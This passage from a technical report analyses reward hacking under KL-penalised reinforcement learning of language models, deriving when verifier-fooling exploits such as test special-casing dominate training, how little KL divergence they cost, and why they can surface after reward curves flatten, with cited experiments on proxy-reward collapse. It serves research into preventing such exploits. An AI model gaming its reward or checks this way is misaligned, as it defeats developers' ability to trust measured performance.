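The left side is the reward for a response minus its contribution to the penalty. The right side is the same for every response, so subtracting a baseline leaves an advantage of zero. There is therefore no net pull further back toward the reference, however long the reward curve stays flat.

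The cancellation holds on average but not in every group. Suppose the reference answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.2$. At the optimum 2.6% of answers are wrong, so about 65% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers. In those groups only the penalty can move the policy, and it pulls toward the reference and its wrong answers. The reward pushes back in the other 35%. The expected gradient can therefore be zero even when most groups in the training log have zero reward variance.

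### Responses with equal reward keep their reference odds

The constant $Z$ drops out of the ratio between two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis on the resulting formula:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

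If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the odds stay at their reference value for every $\beta$. In the earlier example, the reference gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and an accepted exploit 0.1, so their odds remain 5 to 1. The exploit's probability rises from 0.1 toward a limit of 0.167 as the mistakes disappear.

With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, every accepted response has the same reward, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with rejected responses filtered out. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat this filtered distribution as the ideal target because it always answers correctly and otherwise stays as close to the reference as possible. They worked with formal proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean, where false positives should be rare. A weaker verifier also accepts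 wrong answers that exploit its flaws, and the filtered distribution keeps them.

The strength of this protection depends on how often the reference succeeds honestly. On a hard prompt, the reference might produce an honest solution with probability $10^{-8}$ and an accepted exploit with probability $10^{-6}$. Exploits then make up 99% of accepted responses at every value of $\beta$.

The odds that a passing response is an exploit are also fixed only within a prompt. Suppose two prompts are sampled equally often. The reference model passes the easy one 90% of the time, with exploits making up 10% of the passes, and the hard one 10% of the time, with exploits making up half. Exploits are then 14% of all accepted responses. Once the policy passes both prompts every time, exploits are 30% of accepted responses, although the odds on each prompt are unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong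 the Same Way*, found that pure filtering raised the share of exploits pooled across prompts by 5.7 percentage points in their setting.

Training without the penalty does not preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses. Li and colleagues point out that under ordinary policy-gradient updates, the more likely of two such responses grows faster. Suppose two accepted responses start at probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and a rejected one at 0.7, each with its own logit. Exact gradient ascent on the reward raises the odds between the accepted responses from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. If the rarer response is an exploit, training without a penalty makes it less likely relative to the honest answer, and the penalty counteracts this.

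Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a tiny transformer trained on single-digit multiplication, where they could compute every response probability exactly. Their verifier accepted one designated wrong answer per prompt. When each wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 prompts, training without a KL penalty cut the share of these hacks among accepted answers by 0.104. The prompts share weights, so training against an answer where the verifier rejected it also made it less likely where the verifier accepted it. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned the share of hacks to its starting value and lowered true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The returning hacks probably explain most of that loss, but a penalty this strong also keeps the policy giving some rejected answers on hard prompts.

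### When a higher-scoring exploit overtakes honest work

Let $h$ be an honest answer and $e$ an exploit that scores higher. The formula for the odds makes the exploit more likely than the honest answer when

$$r(e) - r(h) > \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e)}$$

The right side is the exploit's handicap, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the reference odds against it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, the other with a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The condition predicts a switch at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$, and the simulated policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

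The next example has a much rarer exploit, with only a small advantage in reward:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 1.05 |
| Wrong answers | the rest, about 0.8 | 0 |

The reference odds against the exploit are 200,000 to 1, and the log of that is 12.2. The exploit therefore overtakes when $\beta$ falls below $0.05/12.2 \approx 0.0041$. Multiplying the reference odds by $e^{0.05/\beta}$ gives the odds at the optimum:

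| $\beta$ | Odds of exploit to honest answer | Exploit's share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 to 57,300 | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | 1 to 1,350 | 0.07% |
| 0.005 | 1 to 9.1 | 9.9% |
| 0.004 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 0.003 | 87 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 0.001 | $2.6\times10^{16}$ to 1 | nearly 100% |

Wrong answers have almost disappeared in every row, so a log of only passes and failures would show the same flat curve for each. At $\beta = 0.01$, the exploit's larger penalty cancels its extra reward. The honest answer's reward less its penalty is $1 - 0.01\ln(0.9993/0.2) = 0.984$, and the exploit's is $1.05 - 0.01\ln(0.00074/0.000001) = 0.984$.

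The exploit's rarity affects the threshold only through its logarithm, so making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers the threshold only from 0.0041 to 0.0026. Doubling its reward advantage to 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.0082. If the exploit is as common as the honest answer under the reference, the KL penalty favours neither, and any reward advantage is enough to make the exploit more likely. *GARDO* (2025) uses this case to explain reward hacking in image-generating diffusion models. When two samples are equally likely under the reference and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, the optimal policy favours the worse one.

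The thresholds assume a $\beta$ that multiplies the KL of the whole response, and a penalty with the correct gradient. Common GRPO code departs from the second assumption by putting the $k_3$ estimator in the loss, which penalises the swapped KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different optimum for that penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards still preserve the odds, but the handicap for a rare exploit nearly vanishes. At $\beta = 0.01$ the formula gives the exploit 95% of the probability, the honest answer 4% and wrong answers 0.8%. The exploit overtakes at $\beta \approx 0.11$ instead of 0.0041, if the code applies the estimator to whole responses. The swapped KL is an average over the reference's responses, so it charges the policy for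 abandoning common responses and almost nothing for adopting a rare one.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation also raises the threshold. When a group contains only honest answers and exploits, the reward gap of 0.05 between them becomes at least 2. In large groups, with the correct KL gradient left outside the standardisation, $\beta$ must exceed about 0.16 to keep the exploit in the minority. The textbook threshold is therefore too low for much real training code.

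### What makes the policy move back

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective stays the same when the reward curve flattens. The policy reduces its use of an exploit only if it has gone past that optimum or if something changes the optimum.

Noisy updates can push the exploit's share of responses above its resting level. Suppose $\beta = 0.01$ and a run of unlucky batches raises that share to 10%. The exploit's reward minus its KL penalty is then $1.05 - 0.01\ln(0.1/0.000001) = 0.935$, compared with 0.985 for the honest answer. The exploit therefore has a negative advantage, and training reduces its share, but only to the 0.07% in the table.

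Raising $\beta$ moves the optimum toward the reference. In the example, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the exploit's share at the optimum from nearly 100% to 0.07%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that higher $\beta$ held the policy at a lower KL in a sweep with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. But the location of the new optimum doesn't determine how long a policy takes to reach it. A policy that has already reached the optimum for $\beta = 0.001$ gives the honest answer a probability of about $4\times10^{-17}$. It will never sample that answer, so training on its own samples can't reinforce it directly.

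Developers can also repair the reward. If the exploit's score falls from 1.05 to 1, the odds of an exploit at the optimum return to 1 to 200,000 for every $\beta$. If the score falls to 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.01$ produces essentially no exploits. This repair works at any penalty strength, provided the policy still samples something better.

### The penalty as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tilted reference policy is the posterior. Training approximates the posterior by variational inference, minimising the policy's KL divergence from it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which in the example is the exploit.

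In the example, the prior odds are 200,000 to 1 against the exploit. At $\beta = 0.01$, the evidence favours the exploit by $e^5$, or 148 to 1, which is too little to overcome those odds. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.001 raises that ratio to its tenth power, as if ten independent observations had each favoured the exploit by 148 to 1. A small $\beta$ therefore treats small differences in the proxy reward as strong evidence, and a plateau is not a reason to trust them that much.

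Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. An exploit that dominates $\pi^*$ is a fault in the target, so a better optimizer would only reproduce the exploit more accurately. They take the reward model as given but acknowledge that language models can exploit its errors.

### Whether the optimum is collapsed by design

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty, which the Bayesian account presents as a safeguard against collapse onto a few outputs, does not prevent it under common settings because the optimal policy is itself collapsed. One reason is that the odds between two responses grow exponentially with their reward difference. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. The other reason is that equally rewarded responses keep their reference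 odds, so if one of two correct answers is far more common under the reference, it stays far more common, and lowering $\beta$ does not help the rare one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because $\pi^*$ gives every response a non-zero probability if the reference policy does. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "collapse", since an honest answer with a probability of $4\times10^{-17}$ is still in the distribution, but no user will ever see it.

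The evidence for collapse in a language model is less clear than the algebra. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random 1 or 2, with equal reward for either. Across several values of $\beta$ and several seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was already more likely under the base model. But the optimum keeps the base model's odds, so any run that settled on 2 must have ended somewhere other than the optimum.

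Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected reward multiplies each outcome's update by its own probability, so small differences in probability grow. They argue that a KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. Kruszewski and colleagues instead attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence to the target, which only lightly penalises a policy for missing some of the target's high-probability regions.

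Dymetman adds that a real model may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. In a toy test, a model had to produce three tokens with the first equal to the last, but could look back only one token. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were valid. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model put 97% of its probability on three of them, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one. This could favour exploits, since a fixed string that fools a judge is easier to learn than a varied set of honest solutions.

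GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy for collapse that raises the rewards of responses that pass a quality threshold until all are equally likely at the optimum. Being rare under the reference then no longer makes a passing response less likely. In the example, with the threshold at 1, the exploit would get half of the probability at every $\beta$, which is better than the nearly 100% it gets without the remedy at $\beta = 0.001$, but far worse than the 0.07% at $\beta = 0.01$. In their test on open-ended chat, the method scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 for a standard baseline, with standard errors of about 0.1. The test therefore gave no sign of extra exploitation, though a second reward model may share the first one's errors.

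## How much exploitation fits inside a small KL divergence

Residual slack is the room left for exploits at the optimum of the penalised objective. It depends on how much KL divergence an exploit adds, and even a behaviour that is very rare under the reference model can add little.

### The price of a rare behaviour

Take a set $S$ of responses, such as all those that fool a judge, and suppose the reference produces one of them with probability $p$. The policy that stays closest to the reference while producing only responses in $S$ keeps their relative odds and drops everything else. Each response in $S$ becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so every log-ratio is $\ln(1/p)$, and the KL is their average:

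$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A one-in-a-million behaviour costs 13.8 nats, which is 0.014 per token over a 1,000-token response.

A policy that shows the behaviour in a fraction $a$ of its responses needs a KL of at least $a\ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}$. For $p$ equal to one in a million:

| Share of responses | KL per response (nats) | KL per token over 1,000 tokens |
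|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.0062 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 0.0138 |

The relevant probability is the total over all responses that exploit the reward. Any particular 1,000-token response is extremely unlikely, but a program can special-case its tests in a huge number of ways, and the probabilities of all those programs add up.

Multiplying the KL divergence by $\beta$ gives the penalty in units of reward. Switching entirely to a one-in-a-million behaviour incurs a penalty of 0.55 at DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, and 0.014 at DeepSeek-R1's 0.001. Both figures again assume that the penalty applies to the whole response's KL and that rewards are not standardised.

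Best-of-$n$ selection samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ on its KL divergence from the reference. Picking the best of 1,000 responses therefore produces a divergence of at most 5.9 nats, but it can still select responses that exploit the scorer's errors. Wahi also points out that KL divergence alone doesn't determine which policies are riskier, because a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit near the reference, while a large one can favor responses that the scorer judges accurately.

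### A logged KL below 0.01

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with GRPO and $\beta = 0.02$. Their proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. Early in the run, accuracy fell quickly while the logged KL stayed tiny:

| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
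|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

By the formula above, moving accuracy from 0.50 to 0.333 takes a KL of at least 0.057 nats per response, about eight times the logged value of 0.00725. If the logged value were the KL of a whole response, the fall in accuracy would be hard to explain. This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because with 84 questions the measured fall has a standard error of roughly 7 points.

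The logged figure is probably an average per token rather than per response, but Sahoo and Shenk do not specify this or name their training library. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular implementation, describes its logged KL as an average "calculated over generated completions", which could mean either. The code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* averages the KL over tokens. Responses in the legal experiment grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to the limit of 256 later in training. If the figure is per token, a logged 0.00725 corresponds to between 1.0 and 1.9 nats per response.

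A KL divergence of one nat is enough to raise a behaviour from 10% to 69% of responses, and nearly enough to raise one from one in a million to one in ten. Long responses are not rare to begin with, so exploiting this proxy took little KL divergence.

Averaging over tokens makes the logged KL look small, but it does not weaken the penalty by the same factor, because the Hugging Face code averages the reward term over tokens too. $\beta$ therefore still weighs the summed KL against the advantage. The penalty was weak here mainly because $\beta$ was only 0.02. At that value, even a summed KL of 1.9 nats gives a penalty of only about 0.04, while standardised advantages are typically around 1.

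By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Its responses had filled the token limit, which may have cut off the answer line. The experiment used only one model and one random seed, but it suggests that a model with a KL of 0.007 is not necessarily "almost unchanged".

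### When an enormous reward costs almost nothing

The rarer a behaviour is, the larger its KL penalty, so it is worth adopting only if it brings enough reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens if rare responses can have extremely large rewards.

They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference scores above $t$. The distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

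$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a power law such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-2}$ is heavy-tailed.

Their first theorem says that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some distribution has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL below any chosen positive number. The proof raises the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, because each of those responses scores more than $t$. The KL is at most about

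$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises while the gain stays at $c$.

With $\bar F(t) = t^{-2}$, the reference scores above one million with probability $10^{-12}$. Moving 0.1% of the policy's probability there costs

$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

and adds at least 1,000 to the average reward. Moving one millionth of the probability to scores above one billion adds at least as much reward for 0.00003 nats. With the light tail $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, by contrast, moving 0.1% of the probability above one million costs about 1,000 nats.

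The heavy tail also makes the normalising constant $Z$ of the tilted reference policy infinite, however large $\beta$ is, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

A further theorem extends the result to language models, using the fact that generation only appends tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished response. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies with near-zero KL, an arbitrarily high proxy reward, and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

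The theorems for the light-tailed case are more reassuring. A bounded KL implies a bounded average reward, and a KL near zero implies a reward gain near zero. If the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are also independent and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ toward zero makes the average true reward grow without limit. The tilt factorises as $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and because of independence the error's factor cancels on normalising, so the true reward is tilted as if there were no error.

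If the error is not independent of the true reward, selecting for a high proxy score can fail even when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses with large errors, so as the selection threshold rises, the average true reward falls back to zero.

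### What the tested reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

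Sampling can miss an extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

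This is good evidence against heavy tails in those models, but weaker evidence that a KL penalty makes them safe. The search did not target fluent text, whereas policies trained from a language model can find fluent exploits at a far smaller KL divergence. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, and suggest this dependence is why earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard lowered the true reward.

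The theorem also does not predict that training will find the catastrophic policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both keep growing, possibly along with the true reward. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL at a fixed target. A policy in such a run can gain reward without more KL by making its exploits more extreme and either making them rarer or lowering the quality of its other responses. They expect quality to suffer most, though they argue this from a toy model rather than prove it.

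### A reference that is unsure of itself

When the reward is heavy-tailed, exploits need only a small KL divergence because their reward is so large. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem, which can arise even if the reward is bounded. The reference policy only predicts what a trusted agent would do, and a careful predictor does not rule out behaviour unless it has enough evidence to do so.

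Suppose the trusted agent never takes a certain action, but the reference gives it a 1% probability. A policy identical to the reference has zero KL from the reference but infinite KL from the trusted agent. Training a good imitator only ensures that the trusted agent's behaviour is likely under the imitator, not the reverse.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of all computable models. Each model's starting weight halves for every additional bit in its program, and the imitator updates the weights on the trusted agent's past actions. The theorem also requires an event that has never happened before and has a short description. Under these conditions, once the event happens, some policy can come as close as desired to the best achievable reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a fixed limit. That limit is a constant plus the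 lengths of the programs that define the reward, the event, and a number combining the target value with the probability of the history so far.

For any model in the average, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts reward-seeking actions. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the second model loses weight only for its extra program length. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability. By the $\ln(1/p)$ rule, following that policy adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence per extra bit. A 20-bit switch therefore adds at most 13.9 nats, about as much as a one-in-a-million behaviour, and this total covers the rest of the episode, however long it is.

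More training data helps very little. It only makes simple, unprecedented events scarcer, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Concluding that this is dangerous requires the further premise that near-maximal reward is bad because the reward is flawed. The theorem shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward and a small KL divergence exists. A real optimizer still has to find that policy, and no real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

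To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. An open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, played the student and served as the reference. The reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. They built the policy so that its KL divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty.

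The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student tended to respond with empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns. After those, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. When allowed 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit more rewarded turns into the conversation.

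In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7%. With the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL instead of the KL per token.

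They estimate that a teacher would repeatedly answer with silence in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$), so the agent was probably further from the human data than from the model of that data. The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour adds little KL divergence from an imitator, but it does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple, or the claim about unprecedented events.

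### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any model that remains plausible given the data. Suppose three equally weighted models give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and $10^{-9}$. The average is 0.0037, so a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 5.6 nats from the average, compared with 20.7 nats from the minimum.

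If one of the plausible models is the true model of the trusted agent, the minimum never exceeds the agent's real probability. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the agent. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 wherever the models disagree, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. In the theory, it asks less often as it learns.

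Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. Staying close to human behaviour might also limit how far a model can surpass it.

### What the penalty does guarantee

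Bounded rewards rule out catastrophic Goodhart, because no response can bring in enough reward to justify an arbitrarily small probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference averages $R$ on a prompt, the formula for the tilted reference policy gives

$$\pi^*(S) \le p\,e^{(1-R)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.04$ and $R = 0.8$, the exponential is 148, so a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 0.015% of responses at the optimum. With $R = 0.2$, the exponential is nearly 500 million, so the bound exceeds 1 and does not limit the behaviour. The penalty therefore protects best on prompts that the reference already handles well. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward can cause other problems, such as giving a stock-trading agent no incentive to avoid very large losses.

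KL is also better than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, the best policy adds probability only to reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference. This is little help for language models because, as Wahi notes, they normally give every permitted sequence some probability.

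A more general guarantee comes from treating the penalty as insurance against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an adversary that sees the policy and subtracts an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response. A negative amount raises the reward. In this report's notation (their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here), the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

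$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

For every such change, the policy's average changed reward is at least its original penalised objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)-\Delta(y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The adversary's most damaging choice is $\Delta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which turns the inequality into an equality. Maximising the penalised objective therefore maximises the reward under the worst allowed change. The tilted reference policy achieves this maximum for every $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ protects against larger changes.

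*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proved an earlier result of this kind. It also trained agents on altered rewards in simulated control tasks and tested them on the true rewards. On a running task, an agent with an entropy bonus did better than one without, but too large a bonus made performance worse.

### Reward errors outside the guarantee

The allowed set excludes the most obvious correction, lowering an exploit's reward and changing nothing else, because that would make the sum exceed 1. The adversary has to raise other rewards to compensate, but the increase is negligible if the exploit is rare and the cut is small. With $p$ equal to one in a million and $\beta = 0.01$, cutting the exploit's reward by 0.1 requires raising all the others by only 0.0002.

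No allowed change can cut the exploit's reward by more than $\beta\ln(1/p)$, because the exploit's own term, $p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$, must not exceed 1. This limit is $\beta$ times the KL divergence given at the start of the section. It is 0.138 in the example, but only 0.023 for a common exploit with a reference probability of 10%.

The rewards for many real exploits should be cut by far more. The one-in-a-million exploit in the previous section's example scored 1.05, and its true reward could well be zero. The guarantee covers a cut of 1.05 only if $\beta$ is above 0.076. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy exploits almost every time and has a penalised objective of 1.036. The policy earns at least 1.036 under every reward function in the set, but if the exploit's true reward is zero, the true reward function is outside the set and the policy earns almost no true reward.

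A policy can still do well when the error lies outside the set, where the penalty is not certain to help. At $\beta = 0.01$, for example, the same exploit made up only 0.07% of responses, so the loss of true reward would be tiny.

Pessimism can also apply to the reward itself, as in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which replaces an uncertain reward with

$$\tilde r = -\beta_r\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta_r}\big]$$

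where the average runs over the plausible values of the reward. The coefficient $\beta_r$ has a different role from the KL coefficient, although the paper sets them equal for simplicity. With $\beta_r = 0.1$, a response that is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1 gets a reward of 0.07, while one that certainly deserves 0.9 keeps 0.9. This could penalise a common exploit, which a KL penalty would hardly touch, but only if the reward model is unsure about it.

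If the verifier accepts an exploit with complete confidence, neither approach can distinguish it from a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no correction based only on the verifier's feedback and the policy can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct responses. Their argument swaps which accepted responses are exploits and which are correct. The rewards, policy and KL stay the same, so the correction does too. A correction that reduces exploits in one case therefore reduces correct responses in the other.

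## Why an exploit can surface long after the reward curve flattens

The tilted reference policy gives the policy's final distribution but not how long the policy takes to reach it. An exploit that will eventually dominate can take thousands of steps to do so, and the proxy reward can look flat for most of them.

### How fast an idealised policy moves

Suppose each training step multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its penalised reward, with step size $\eta$:

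$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\Big)$$

Collecting the powers gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta r(y)}$$

Let $L_t$ be the log-odds of the exploit against the honest answer at step $t$, let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the same log-odds under the reference, and let $g$ be the exploit's extra reward. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, so

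$$L_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,L_t + \eta\beta\,L_{\text{ref}} + \eta g$$

The log-odds stop changing at $L^* = L_{\text{ref}} + g/\beta$, which is the tilted reference policy again. Subtracting $L^*$ from both sides gives $L_{t+1} - L^* = (1-\eta\beta)(L_t - L^*)$, so the distance to the resting value shrinks by a fraction $\eta\beta$ per step. A policy that starts at the reference therefore follows

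$$L_t = L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{g}{\beta}\Big[1-(1-\eta\beta)^t\Big]$$

and with no penalty this becomes a straight line, $L_{\text{ref}} + \eta g t$.

In the earlier three-response example, the honest answer scored 1, the wrong answers 0 and a one-in-a-million exploit 1.05. With $\eta = 0.05$, the timing is:

| $\beta$ | Honest answers reach 99% against wrong ones | Exploit overtakes the honest answer | Relaxation time $1/(\eta\beta)$ |
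|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | step 120 | step 4,900 | none |
| 0.001 | step 120 | step 5,600 | 20,000 steps |
| 0.003 | step 121 | step 8,800 | 6,700 steps |
| 0.004 | step 121 | step 18,700 | 5,000 steps |
| 0.01 | step 123 | never | 2,000 steps |

The honest answer has to gain 6.0 units of log-odds relative to the wrong ones, with a reward gap of 1. The exploit has to gain 12.2 units relative to the honest answer, with a reward gap of only 0.05, so it takes about 41 times as long. The step size is arbitrary, but without a penalty this ratio does not depend on it.

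The reward curve shows almost none of the exploit's growth. Without a penalty, the exploit's share rises from 0.001% at step 300 to 0.9% at step 3,000, while the average reward changes by less than 0.001. The share then rises from 10% to 90% between about step 4,000 and step 5,800, and the reward increases by 0.04. A developer with a good model at step 3,000 would lose it by continuing to train because the curve looked stable.

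A small KL penalty mostly delays the exploit. At $\beta = 0.001$ the delay is about 700 steps, because the policy is still far from its resting value and the pull toward the reference is weak. Only a penalty above the threshold of 0.0041 keeps the exploit in the minority permanently.

The same relaxation time limits how quickly the penalty can undo an exploit. If an exploit earns the same reward as the honest answer and noise has pushed it above its reference odds, its excess log-odds halve every 1,400 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ and every 13,900 steps at $\beta = 0.001$. If the higher-scoring exploit has fully taken over at $\beta = 0.001$ and the developers raise $\beta$ to 0.01, it stays in the majority for another 3,700 steps. If they instead leave $\beta$ at 0.001 and repair the reward so that the exploit scores 0, it loses its majority in about 730 steps. Both figures are too low for real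 training, because the idealised update can raise the probability of an honest answer that the policy no longer samples.

### Waiting for the first sample

The idealised update also raises the exploit's log-odds from the first step, even if the policy has never produced it, but real training learns from samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 samples per step (16 responses to each of 32 questions), so a response with probability one in a million would appear about once every 2,000 steps. The wait varies widely, with a 5% chance that the response appears within the first 100 steps and a 5% chance that it has still not appeared after 5,800.

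Learning the honest task can make the exploit appear sooner. In the example, as the wrong answers disappear, their probability shifts to the other responses in proportion to their current probabilities, and the exploit becomes about five times as common. It then appears about once every 390 steps, even though it has not yet earned any reward.

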